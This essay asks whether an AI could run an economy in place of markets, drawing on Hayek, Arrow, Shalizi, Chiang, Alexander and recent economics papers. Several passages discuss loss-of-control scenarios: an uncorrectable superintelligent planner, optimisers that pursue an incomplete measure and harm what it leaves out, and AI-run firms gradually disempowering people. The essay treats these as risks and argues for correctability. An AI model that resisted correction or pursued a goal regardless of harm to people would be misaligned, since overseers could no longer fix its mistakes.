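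A more basic objection is that this plan is enlightened despotism by a ruler nobody can contest, not any form of socialism that socialists have defended. One answer is that doing nothing could be just as authoritarian if a few owners of AI end up with nearly all the wealth and everyone else has to live on their terms. That is a good reason to worry about private control, but it doesn't make a ruler nobody can remove safe. The plan would also give people equal incomes but no power over the system that pays them.

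The constitution doesn't solve the problem either. Whoever can still correct the superintelligence has enormous power, so Parson's worry about capture applies even more strongly. If nobody can correct it, any mistake in the constitution is permanent, whereas a legislature that set one of Max's four numbers badly could change it the following year.

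## How is the analogy used against giving an AI control?

Of the best-known writers who compare capitalism with AI, the science fiction writers Charles Stross and Ted Chiang were criticising companies, and the political scientist Henry Farrell and his co-author Shalizi were correcting what they see as a mistake about language models. None of them was arguing against Max or Fresco's computers, so anyone who turns their work against an AI-run economy has to add a premise about what such an AI would be like. That premise is often the weakest in the argument.

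### The warning from slow AIs

The warning argument goes roughly like this:

1. Companies and markets pursue some measure, such as profit, and damage what it leaves out.
2. People inside them often know about the damage, but this doesn't stop it.
3. Laws restrain them late and incompletely.
4. An AI in charge of the economy would pursue its measure more effectively and would be harder to restrain.
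5. Therefore, we should not put one in charge.

The first and third premises are in Stross's *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. He calls corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. Each has an overt goal, such as making cars or beer, and all share an implicit goal of bringing in revenue, because a company that fails at this goes bust or gets bought. Like Maly, he thinks companies sometimes find it easier to change the world around them than to pursue the overt goal. Carmakers, for example, lobbied for laws that suited cars, which was bad for buses and trams. Stross treats carmakers, oil companies, road builders and insurers as one system, whose side effects include about 1.25 million road deaths a year.

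Stross credits government rules with making cars much safer than they were in the 1930s, when brakes on all four wheels were optional. But industries can capture their regulators, and the law is slow. The European rule that websites must warn visitors about cookies took effect in 2011, when companies already had other ways to track people. He expects the law to do even worse against software that changes faster than a company does, and this is part of the fourth premise.

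He doesn't draw the conclusion about AI-run economies. In the talk he dismisses the Singularity, calls transhumanism a "warmed-over Christian heresy", and sees little evidence that self-directed, human-like AI is coming soon. He also admits that real companies have several aims, including those of whoever is running them, which makes them less single-minded than the "paperclip maximiser", the hypothetical AI that turns all the metal it can reach into paperclips.

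Chiang (2017) supplies the second premise in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that such a clever machine would never ask whether this was a good idea, until he realised that companies don't ask either. The people who run them can, but he says that capitalism doesn't reward them for it and trains them to let the market decide what "good" means. He also finds it ironic that people hope to give AIs friendly goals when they did nothing to make Facebook's or Amazon's goals serve the public.

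That last remark is probably the most damaging to the proposals in the previous section. If a society can't make Facebook serve the public, it may not do better with a planner. But failing with companies doesn't prove that we would fail with an AI, as a reader points out in a comment on Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017), an economist's reply to Chiang. A company already has owners who profit from its present goals and will defend them. A new planner would not have such owners at first, though Parson expects people to fight over its objective function too.

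The fourth premise is plausible because optimising an incomplete measure more effectively can make things worse. Suppose a bakery is deciding how many lorries to run at night. The first adds 11 to its profit and each further lorry adds 2 less than the one before, so the sixth adds 1 and a seventh would lose money. The first lorry does 1 of harm to the neighbours by disturbing their sleep, and each further lorry does 2 more than the one before. A manager who stops at three out of habit makes a profit of 27 and does 9 of harm, for a net benefit of 18. A system that maximises profit runs six lorries, makes 36 and does 36 of harm, for a net benefit of zero.

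Chiang himself drew a nearly opposite conclusion about AI. He describes the superintelligence that Silicon Valley fears as "a form of unchecked capitalism", imagined by technologists who assume it would behave as ruthlessly as they do. He thinks they sincerely fear a threat that isn't real, and he worries much more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. He asks companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, but doesn't ask them to abandon it. In a later interview, reported in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he said that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it.

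The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in 2018 in the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepts much of the comparison and says that evolution, capitalism and politics are all optimisation processes, as a superintelligence would be. In his example, everyone who works at Facebook knows that people value time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. He expects a superintelligence to be similarly indifferent to human values that it understands perfectly well.

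Alexander rejects the step from this likeness to the claim that AI fears are absurd. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion power plants and that engineers will therefore never build one. He also argues that the fear began with the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, not with billionaires who saw themselves in the machines. Technology executives took it up later. Some of his readers answered that Chiang was really writing about capitalism and took no position on AI. That seems too generous, since Chiang denies that the fears reflect a real threat.

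If Alexander is right, a superintelligent planner could be very dangerous, and Chiang was wrong to play this down, so Alexander's reply is not a defence of an AI-run economy. But it does limit how far the history of companies can support the warning argument. Companies and AIs both optimise, but that doesn't tell us how much harm an AI planner would do, just as the fact that the Sun and a power plant can both run on fusion doesn't tell us how dangerous the plant is. Alexander also cautions against taking the comparison too far. The fourth premise therefore needs evidence about AI systems, including how their power and speed compare with a company's.

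### Monsters we already live with

The nothing-new argument also starts from the resemblance, but its conclusion is calmer:

1. We have lived for about two centuries with vast, inhuman systems for processing information, such as markets and bureaucracies.
2. AI is another system of this kind.
3. People made the earlier systems tolerable by building laws and institutions around them.
4. Therefore, AI calls for the same sort of politics, and for no special hope or fear.

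The best-known version of the analogy began with an internet joke. People who work on language models sometimes draw them as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from a novel by H. P. Lovecraft, wearing a friendly mask. In the novel, shoggoths are artificial servants that rebelled against their makers. In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an essay for *The Economist*, Farrell and Shalizi (2023) accept the comparison but say that "we've lived among shoggoths for centuries" and call them the market system, bureaucracy and electoral democracy. Farrell quotes the essay in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*.

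A longer version, *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023), says that none of these systems is intelligent or able to make its own choices. Farrell thinks that calling markets artificial intelligences is the same mistake as calling language models intelligent. He would therefore keep the word "alien" and drop "intelligence".

Farrell and Shalizi set out the reasoning more fully in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), a paper in *Science* written with Gopnik and the social scientist James Evans. It describes a price as a "lossy" summary, meaning that it leaves out detail that nobody can recover from it. A toymaker can't work out from the price of tin that a mine has closed. A language model is also a lossy summary, of an enormous amount of text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier applicants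 and millions of other letter writers. Shalizi (2025) is blunter on his own site, where he calls these models a new form of information retrieval rather than minds.

The third premise comes from the same paper. Libel laws and peer review tempered the effects of print, and deposit insurance and the US Securities and Exchange Commission tempered the effects of markets. Farrell and colleagues stress that people had to fight for these institutions and keep revising them.

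These authors think AI could change society as much as print or markets did, so the label "nothing new" fits them only loosely. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as social technology*, complain that stories about AIs turning the galaxy into paperclips are not weird enough. But they reject the hope that artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human abilities in every area, will solve the lasting problems of social organisation. They expect AI to ease some problems, worsen others and create new ones. This comes close to an objection to AI-run economies, although their main example is government bureaucracy.

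The forum post *We shouldn’t fear superintelligence because it already exists* is more optimistic. It lists four reasons to think AI might threaten human survival: it is superintelligent, it may improve itself exponentially, it is hard to align with human aims, and nobody can see how it works. It argues that markets also have all four features and humanity has survived them, so the four together can't be enough to threaten human survival.

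Markets alone could refute the claim that anything with these features threatens human survival, but only if they have the features in the same sense as the feared AI. The post counts markets as superintelligent because they outproduce unorganised people, which is a low standard. One of its critics imagines 15 cats that live behind walls and trade through chutes. By the critic's figures, the cats together have as many synapses, the connections between brain cells, as one human, yet no system of trade would let them learn abstract mathematics. Offers and payments carry very little information compared with what passes between the parts of a single brain. This is a good reason to think an integrated mind could be far more capable than a market, though it doesn't show that anyone will build one.

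The same discussion contains a seemingly stronger objection. Companies that rely more on AI might keep beating companies that rely on people, until machines can outbid people for the farmland they need for food. This would produce an AI-run economy that nobody had chosen. Another commenter treats the story as a possibility rather than a forecast. Even so, it weakens the argument from survival. People may have survived centuries of markets in large part because businesses needed them as workers and customers.

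The second premise is harder to defend for AI agents, which take actions of their own rather than just answer questions. In 2025 Farrell and colleagues accepted that an artificial system could in principle perceive the world, revise its beliefs and form new goals, but thought existing systems were very far from this. Developers now routinely connect language models to software tools and let them carry out long tasks with little supervision. Farrell and Shalizi still call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

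Even if AI systems have no motives of their own, one that set the price of flour wouldn't need them. It would need a record of stocks and sales, a target someone had given it, and the authority to change prices to reach that target. On List's account, this would probably be enough to make it an agent. Library catalogues and markets are not agents in this sense, so we can learn less from two centuries of living with markets about such a planner than about a chatbot.

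Much of the political conclusion still holds, because a planner that acts would need auditors, courts and someone with the power to switch it off. But companies and government departments would be better precedents than markets because, like the planner, they can pursue targets.

### Knowledge that no single AI could gather

The no-replacement argument doesn't depend on AI being dangerous:

1. Good economic decisions depend on facts about costs, wants and local conditions that are scattered among millions of people.
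2. Market prices put these facts to use without anyone having to collect them.
3. No single AI could gather the facts, or find a good enough substitute for them, without a market.
4. Therefore, an AI that replaced the market would make worse decisions.

Hayek held the first two premises, and in 1945 he argued for something like the third about human planners. Applying it to AI goes beyond what he argued. Danzig makes the weaker claim that markets will have the advantage for the foreseeable future.

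Even if all three premises are true, the argument is stronger against an AI that abolishes prices than against one that corrects them, as Parson's Pigovian Max would. When the tin mine closed, cutting off buyers at random cost about 25 more than letting the price rise. An AI that replaced the price and knew nothing about the buyers would presumably do as badly. But if it also stopped the mines from polluting a river, and this was worth 30 more than it cost, people would still be about 5 better off than under the unregulated market. They would be 30 better off if an AI or an ordinary regulator protected the river and left the price alone.

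The third premise is about what machines can find out, and the resemblance between markets and minds can't show whether it is true. Farrell asks, but doesn't answer, whether systems built on language models might carry more information than prices do, including some tacit knowledge, know-how that people use but can't fully write down. Anyone who relies on the premise needs separate evidence about what an AI could learn and how.

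This argument, that an AI would know too little to run the economy, is also in some tension with the warning that it would optimise too well. Both could be true of an AI that had great power over firms and poor information about their customers. But evidence that an AI understood the economy very well would strengthen the warning's fourth premise and undermine this argument's third.

### Whose purpose?

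Supporters of an AI-run economy can reply with the argument from purpose:

1. A market has no intent, so it serves human welfare only as a side effect.
2. People could give an AI the goal of serving human welfare.
3. A capable system that aims at welfare will serve it better than a system that doesn't.
4. Therefore, a capable AI could run the economy better than a market does.

Parson and Banks both defend planning partly on these grounds. Hayek thought the market's lack of a common purpose was one of its main advantages.

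In the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976), Hayek contrasts a market with a household or a firm. A firm uses its resources for a single set of aims, ranked by importance. A market has no such ranking, so people with different aims can help each other without agreeing on those aims. A mine can sell tin to a church for organ pipes and to an atheist society for badges. The miners don't have to approve of either, and nobody has to decide whether worship matters more than unbelief. An AI that allocated tin to maximise welfare would have to weigh one use against the other.

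Hayek accepted that this has a harsh side. He thought that only people's conduct could be just or unjust, and that a distribution of income nobody intended was therefore neither. In Farrell's summary, Hayek's view is that markets can't care whether they crush the powerless, and shouldn't be made to.

The economist Kenneth Arrow found a different obstacle to giving an economy a common purpose. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he asked whether any rule could turn individual people's rankings of the options into one ranking for the whole society. Majority voting can fail even in a very small case. Suppose three citizens have to choose what an AI should spend money on:

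| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen 1 | Hospitals | Buses | Parks |
| Citizen 2 | Buses | Parks | Hospitals |
| Citizen 3 | Parks | Hospitals | Buses |

Suppose two of three people prefer hospitals to buses, two prefer buses to parks, and two prefer parks to hospitals. An AI told to do what the majority prefers would have no best option, however powerful its computers were.

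It could award points instead, say 2 for a first choice and 1 for a second. Suppose there are now five citizens. Three rank hospitals first, buses second and parks third, and the other two rank buses first, parks second and hospitals third. Buses win with 7 points to 6 for hospitals. If those two citizens then decide they like parks least, hospitals move up to second place on their lists and win by 8 points to 7. Nobody has changed their mind about whether they prefer hospitals or buses, but society's ranking of the two has reversed.

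Arrow proved that with three or more options every rule has some problem of this kind. He required a rule to:

- work whatever rankings people have
- produce a complete and consistent social ranking
- put one option above another if everyone does
- rank any two options using only people's rankings of those two.

The only rules that meet all four conditions make one person a dictator, whose strict preferences always become society's.

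This is a serious problem for the idea that an AI could simply find out what the public wants, but a public purpose is still possible. Majority voting works well when the options lie on a line and each voter prefers options closer to their own favourite. If three voters want the gains of worse-off people to count 1, 2 and 5 times as much as other people's, respectively, a majority prefers 2 to any other number. The public could therefore choose Parson's four numbers by majority vote, one at a time, at least if each voter's favourite value for one number doesn't depend on the others.

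Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only people's rankings. Parson's Max would add up how much each person gains, which avoids the theorem but requires measuring everyone's gains on a common scale. Suppose Max has 100 loaves to share between Ann and Ben, and each person's welfare is the logarithm of the number of loaves they get. Max would give them 50 each. If it concluded that Ann enjoys everything twice as much and doubled all her figures, it would give her about 67 loaves and Ben about 33. Somebody has to choose the scale, and that choice is at least partly moral.

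A market avoids this problem because it doesn't have to rank every possible state of society. It produces one outcome, which favours the wishes of people with more wealth, as it did with Ann and Ben. The church and the atheist society can both pursue their aims if they can pay for the tin. A third group with no money can't, however much its members care. Hayek is right that nobody has to decide which aims matter most, but the market still puts some aims ahead of others.

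Legislatures also have to choose the rules on property, tax and inheritance that determine who can pay. These are collective choices among many options, so Arrow's problem applies to them too. If we keep the market, some of the disagreement about society's aims moves into politics, where it already causes trouble.

Hayek's point is still a strong objection to the more ambitious proposals. In a market, a small and unpopular group can buy tin without persuading anyone that its project is worthwhile, whereas under Fresco's system the group would depend on whether a computer classed its project as wasteful. The objection is weaker against an AI with a limited purpose, such as making sure that nobody goes hungry or correcting the price of coal. People can agree on aims like these without ranking everything else, and they can spend the rest of their money as they like.

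### The warning applies to markets too

Stross and Chiang base the warning argument on how profit-seeking companies behave in existing markets, so it would be strange to conclude from this evidence alone that the market is the safer choice. The bakery will run six lorries a night whether competition or an AI's orders make it maximise profit. In both cases, the harm arises because the goal leaves out the neighbours' sleep.

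The remedies are also similar. A tax of 6 on each lorry would make the bakery stop at three, because the third adds 7 to its profit and the fourth adds only 5. An AI whose objective function included lost sleep would also choose three. Once the measure is right, a stronger optimiser helps, because it is more likely to find the best number.

One commenter on Alexander's post says that misaligned incentives cause trouble in every economic system, and almost certainly cause more in systems that use state force more freely. The second claim may well be true, and if so, it would be a reason to prefer markets to a planner like Feng's. But supporting it requires evidence about governments, which a comparison between companies and AIs doesn't provide.

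Any real measure will leave something out, so it matters how soon people can notice the omission and correct it. Carmakers could lobby against safety rules, but governments eventually imposed them. The warning argument therefore supports choosing a regulated market over a superintelligence that nobody can correct, but it might also support choosing a correctable AI over a market whose largest companies have captured their regulators.

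## Could an AI obtain the knowledge that prices carry?

Economists debated whether a planner could do without market prices long before anyone proposed an AI planner. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a state which owned every mine and factory would have no rational way to choose between production methods. Suppose one bread oven takes 2 tonnes of steel and 10 days of labour to build, and another takes 1 tonne and 30 days. The first is cheaper if a tonne of steel is worth less than 20 days of labour. In a market, the builder can look up the price of steel. If the state owns all the steel and never sells it, it has no price, and Mises thought the planners would have to guess.

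Oskar Lange answered with the trial-and-error pricing that Parson adapted for Price Max. Planners would raise the price of steel when it ran short and lower it when it piled up. In a 1967 essay, *The Computer and the Market*, Lange said that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second, and that the market looked like a calculating device from before the electronic age.

Hayek replied to planners like Lange that nobody had the facts to fill in their equations, an objection now known as the knowledge problem. Besides computing quickly, an AI planner would therefore have to find out what people know, get them to report it honestly, and discover things that nobody knows yet.

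### How big is the calculation?

The best-known estimate comes from *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi 2012), an essay prompted by *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet economists who hoped to plan by computer. One of the novel's characters is the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who developed linear programming. In this method, the planner gives every product a weight and looks for the plan with the highest weighted output that doesn't use more steel, labour or anything else than the country has. Inputs must rise in proportion to output, so twice the bread takes twice the flour. The method partly answers Mises, because it also produces a "shadow price" for steel, which is how much the weighted output would rise with one more tonne.

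Shalizi gives the number of arithmetic steps that the best methods needed as roughly proportional to:

(m + n)^(3/2) · n² · log(1/ε)

Here n is the number of quantities to decide, m is the number of limits on them, and ε is the error the planner will tolerate. If m grows in proportion to n, the work grows as n to the power 3.5, so a thousand times more goods means about 30 billion times more work.

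The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumes that a computer could plan for 12 million quantities in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the planner has to count each product separately in each place. With a thousand places there are 12 billion quantities, and the calculation takes 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years. Accepting an error of one in a thousand instead of one in a million only halves the work. Lange's approach doesn't avoid the problem, since Shalizi knew of no way to compute the best prices faster than the best plan.

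At the pace Shalizi assumed, computer speeds would have doubled about ten times since 2012. But his estimate already included six to eight of those doublings, because he assumed one second when the real figure was a few minutes. The rest would cut the thousand years to somewhere between 60 and 250. Theory has helped more. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song proved that the exponent can be about 2.4, which would reduce 30 billion to roughly 16 million and a thousand years to six months, although their method isn't a practical program for problems of this size. A language model wouldn't change this arithmetic, because it would presumably pass the sums to the same sort of software, but it might help people find better methods.

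Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist who defends socialist planning, argued in 1990 that the work is far smaller because most products need only a few of the others as inputs. Suppose people want 100 tonnes each of coal and tin. Producing a tonne of tin uses 0.2 tonnes of coal, and producing a tonne of coal uses 0.1 tonnes of tin. A first guess of 100 tonnes each is too low because it leaves out what the mines use. Adding that gives 120 tonnes of coal and 110 of tin. The extra tin needs more coal and the extra coal needs more tin, but the corrections shrink quickly. The next round gives 122 and 112, and the one after that 122.4 and 112.2. If each of 12 billion goods needs 100 inputs, a round takes about 1.2 trillion multiplications, a modest job for a large computer. Fernández Salguero ran ninety rounds for a made-up economy of 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second.

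In a follow-up post, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi accepts the arithmetic but denies that it is planning, because Cockshott's method starts after someone has decided how much of everything to make and which oven to build. The choice of oven depends on what steel is worth relative to labour, which was Mises's original question. Shalizi adds that Cockshott states the full problem in some later papers but does not say how much harder it is.

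Other defenders of planning hope to divide the economy into parts that hardly affect each other, so that many computers can work at once. Shalizi replies that the parts are connected, if only because they all need workers. If a planner ignored the weaker connections and gave each part its own processor, each processor would look a lot like a firm, and something like prices would be needed to coordinate them. He cites work by Rob Axtell showing that people trading in pairs can get close to balancing prices in a number of steps that grows only as n², though the result depends on who happens to trade with whom first.

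Shalizi says the difficulty of computing a plan is one of scale, not principle. It also applies only to finding a plan close to the best possible one, which no real market does, and an AI would only have to do better than the market. A fast method that isn't guaranteed to get close to the best plan might be enough. Some cases have no general method for finding the best plan, because costs aren't proportional to output. For example, a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much half empty as full. Markets also handle such cases badly, as Negishi's conditions imply. Computation therefore seems to be the weakest reason to think that an AI couldn't replace prices.

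Shalizi, who made this calculation, was not defending the market. Planners have to choose the weights on bread and coats, but he says that leaving the choice to people with money is "just as much an implicit choice of values" (quoted in *Linear Programming Will Save Us From the Invisible Hand*, 2012). He also thinks Marx was right that everyone confronts the market as "an autonomous and deeply alien force", a line that Paine quotes in *red plenty* (2012). So a person can evidently find the market alien and still doubt that a computer could replace it.

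### What the café manager knows

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) addresses Hayek's objection using the property-rights theory of the firm, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed to explain why it matters who owns a firm's equipment. A café chain, for example, can't use a contract to make a manager learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat, because nobody could prove in court whether she had. She will make the effort if it gets her a better deal later, and that depends on who owns the café.

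In the model, a headquarters and two managers divide what they earn by the Shapley value, which is what each would receive on average if the three arrived in random order and each got whatever their arrival added. Half the time, a manager arrives before headquarters and has to work alone. One time in six she arrives second, after headquarters, and the two work together. One time in three she arrives last, and this part of her reward is the same whoever owns the cafés.

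Suppose some extra effort would add 60 to what the manager and headquarters could earn together from her café, but only 12 to what she could earn there alone. If she owns the café, the effort brings her a sixth of 60 and half of 12, which is 16. If headquarters owns both cafés, she would have nowhere to work alone, so the second part disappears. But headquarters can now run the cafés together, for example by sharing deliveries, which makes her effort more productive. If this doubles the 60, she gets a sixth of 120, or 20, and will try harder than she would as an owner. If it only raises the 60 to 90, she gets 15 and will try less hard. Central ownership is certain to be better when

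λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is the gain from coordination (2 or 1.5 here) and α is the share of the value that the manager could produce alone (12 out of 60, or 0.2). The threshold in this example is 1.6. Central ownership can also be better below it, because headquarters makes more effort when it is the owner.

In Hayek's case, the manager can't pass on her knowledge. When headquarters is working with her alone, owning the other café is useless because nobody present knows how to run it. The gain from coordination disappears, central ownership brings her only 10, and headquarters tries no harder than before, so she should own her café.

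Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI changes this in two ways. First, it can turn tacit knowledge into data by digitising old records, learning from recordings of experts at work, and finding patterns nobody had noticed. A shopkeeper may know that a customer loves peppermint ice cream, and Walmart's head office can now see the same thing in its sales figures. Once headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, the formula above applies again.

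AI also lets headquarters deal with more information at once. If there are N cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them, the condition becomes:

λ > (N/K) · (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 4.8 if headquarters can follow 25 of the cafés, but only by about 1.2 if it can follow all 100.

The model predicts bigger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of all three. In the 1980s a computer at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of the market in the 1970s and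 have over 40 per cent today. Firms that spend heavily on information technology also tend to grow larger.

This evidence supports the idea that better information helps head offices, but most of it is older than modern AI, and concentration has other possible causes, such as mergers and weak competition law. The evidence also comes from firms inside a market. Walmart's head office can observe what people buy at Walmart's prices, but it doesn't have to work out what steel is worth to a carmaker. Its suppliers can refuse its offers, and its customers can go elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that machines learn common cases better than rare ones, and that people may want a human judge or doctor however capable the machine is. They expect such exceptions to shrink.

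The economist Avi Goldfarb, who commented on the paper, thinks knowledge could just as well move the other way, from headquarters to local owners. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, among the people who understand marketing and supply chains, while the manual already spells out many local decisions. An AI that gave a restaurant owner the head office's skill at forecasting demand might let her leave the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this possibility but think central control will still win wherever coordination matters enough. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism. If it does, he says, his own argument would equally imply a new age of small entrepreneurs. We can't tell from the model which of them is right, because the answer depends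 on whose knowledge is easier to copy and who gets access to the best AI.

### If the AI knows, why learn?

In the 2023 Project Syndicate essay *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu defends Hayek on different grounds. He says that Hayek cared about how people create information as well as how they use it, and that much of what Hayek had in mind "cannot enter into statistics". This is less of an obstacle than it was when Hayek was writing in 1945, because statistics then meant totals and averages, whereas an AI can work with every individual sale. But an AI still can't analyse what nobody has recorded, such as a baker's hunch about a new kind of loaf.

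Acemoglu's other objection is that better information would not stop a planner from abusing power. About five million Ukrainians died in the famine of the early 1930s, and he says this was because Stalin used what he knew to take as much grain as he could, not because he miscalculated. Acemoglu is just as uneasy about Google and Microsoft, which he describes as businesses that centralise information, and he concludes that protecting decentralised decisions may now require regulation.

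An AI could also reduce the supply of the knowledge it depends on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) starts from the observation that people often learn about their own situation and about the world in general through the same effort. For example, a toymaker who tries a new alloy learns whether it suits her toys, but she also learns that it rusts, which is useful to other people.

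Suppose the trial costs her 5, is worth 8 to her and is worth 4 to everyone else. She gains 3 and society gains 7. An AI then offers her advice that is worth 6 without any trial. Doing the trial as well would bring her only 2 more, which is less than its cost, so she stops. She is better off by 3, but society's gain falls from 7 to 6 because nobody else learns about the rust.

In the full model, the loss builds up over time. Advice about one's own case is of little use without general knowledge to combine it with, so as general knowledge shrinks, people have even less reason to learn. If people cut their effort sharply enough and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. People are therefore best off with a moderately accurate AI. The policy this implies, according to the MIT Stone Center's summary *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), is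 a temporary ban on such AI while knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

The argument is about AI that gives advice, so applying it to an AI planner extends it. But a planner seems likely to make the problem worse, because a toymaker who must follow orders has even less reason to experiment than one who only gets advice.

Nobody has the figures needed to judge how much weight the model deserves. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites a 25 per cent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, but notes that nobody has measured how strongly people in general cut their effort. It also criticises the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and his co-authors do consider a version in which AIs generate their own data. Some knowledge always survives in that version, but their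 other results still hold unless the AI's data can fully replace human effort. An AI that ran its own trials of alloys could avoid much of the problem.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues use a related model in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* to compare one global system that pools everyone's beliefs with several local or specialised ones. In the model, replacing the specialised systems with the global one makes people's long-run beliefs less accurate on at least one subject. The result is modest, since beliefs could improve on other subjects, but it is a reason to prefer several AIs to one, even if all of them are good.

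### Lies and lucky guesses

A planner also has to rely on people who gain by misleading it. Suppose a factory can make 100 coats a week and the manager gets a bonus for beating the target. If she admits to 100, that becomes her target and she will probably miss it. If she reports 80 and makes 85, she gets the bonus and the country loses 15 coats. She also has reason to request more cloth than she needs, in case some doesn't arrive. Shalizi says there is no good mathematical way to deal with such lies. *Book Review* (2014), a Slate Star Codex post about *Red Plenty*, adds that Soviet managers were strongly rewarded and punished for quantity rather than quality, so ten million defective products counted for more than 9,999,999 excellent ones. But the reviewer doesn't think this was the main fault of the Soviet economy. In the novel, getting supplies to the right factory is the bigger problem.

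Buyers in a market can lie too, but a toymaker who claims to need twice as much tin as she does has to pay for the extra tin. Sellers with market power, such as the company that owned all the tin mines, are harder to keep honest.

An AI could check reports against electricity use, deliveries and camera footage. Fernández Salguero simulated 1,500 people who told a planner how much they needed, and compared honest reports with ones exaggerated by 15 to 140 per cent. Audits caught 91 per cent of the exaggerations, and the people who exaggerated did worse on average than if they had been honest. But the simulated auditor already had a fairly accurate estimate of each person's needs that nobody could tamper with, and a planner with such estimates would have little need to ask people for reports. Parson points out that an AI that ran the factories itself would have no managers to deceive it, although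 it would still need to know what people wanted.

Even honest people can't report facts that don't exist yet. Nobody, including children, knows which toy children will want next Christmas. Toymakers find out by making different toys and seeing which ones sell. Hayek later described competition as a procedure for discovering facts like these. If he was right, an AI can't gather them in advance, however much data it has.

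An AI could run the trials itself, as Parson suggested Max might, but one mind's guesses tend to share the same mistakes. Suppose any new toy has a 10 per cent chance of success. If ten rivals with unrelated ideas each launch one, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If one planner launches ten toys based on the same theory of what children like, they may all succeed or fail together, which would leave the chance of any success at 10 per cent. A sensible AI would vary its guesses on purpose, and real rivals often copy each other, so the true gap is probably smaller. Even so, a rival can spend her own money on an idea that everyone else, including the best-informed planner, considers stupid.

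### A simulated contest

In June 2026 Fernández Salguero reported a computer simulation that directly compared a planner with two markets. The program created artificial economies with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner received demand data with an error of about 3 per cent, calculated the inputs using the same kind of method as Cockshott's, and gave priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms adjusted their output and prices moved with shortages over ten rounds. A "meta-market" added smoother prices and more protection against shortages. A separate part of the program scored each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, pollution and corruption, using 25 sets of weights.

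| | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, ten training economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Average loss, five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Essential demand unmet in a fuel crisis | 8% | 78% | 67% |

The planner won in every economy and under every set of weights. It also won in another hundred economies, and a search program found no conditions under which it would lose to the meta-market. Its narrowest win was in an economy short of capacity, where its loss under one set of weights was 96 per cent of the meta-market's.

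Fernández Salguero explains why the simulated market left 78 per cent of essential demand unmet when the real one fed Paris. The program assigned firms to sectors at random, so in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm, and no firm could move into them however high the price rose. The planner supplied every sector, and the program gave it each industry's input requirements and capacity, along with an average of the local information that Hayek thought a planner couldn't get. The program also set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero.

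In the simulation, each product also always needed the same inputs in the same proportions, and no one could invent a new product or a better way to make an existing one. Innovation appeared only as a penalty in the score. The contest therefore left out discovery, which is probably the market's greatest strength. Fernández Salguero concludes that the result doesn't show planning to be better, and proposes a fairer version in which firms can enter new sectors and both sides can innovate. The simulation is still useful evidence against the claim that the basic arithmetic of planning is too much for a computer.

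### How much of the no-replacement argument survives?

For familiar goods and routine decisions, the premise that no single AI could do without the market's knowledge is weaker than it was in 1945. A head office can now see much of what only the shopkeeper used to know, though nobody has shown that an AI could work out what steel is worth without a market to observe. The premise is strongest where the facts don't exist until competitors have tried something, so it now supports competition better than it supports prices. An AI that set the price of flour might do tolerably well, but if it also decided who could open a bakery, it would prevent many of the experiments it needed to learn from.

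## Where does the comparison between markets and AI break down?

The bakers of Paris fed the city because they wanted its people's money, and most of those people had money because somebody needed their work. An AI that ran the economy might need neither people's money nor their work. We can draw lessons about such an AI from markets only if the two are alike in the respects that matter, and they may differ greatly in how much they depend on people.

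### Dependence on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways in which people keep an economy roughly in line with their interests. Some of their control is explicit, because they can vote, strike, boycott firms and choose what to buy. The rest is implicit, because firms and governments can't function without people, and this protects people even if nobody in charge cares about them. A bakery that treats its staff badly enough has nobody to run the ovens, and a government that lets its people starve loses taxpayers and soldiers.

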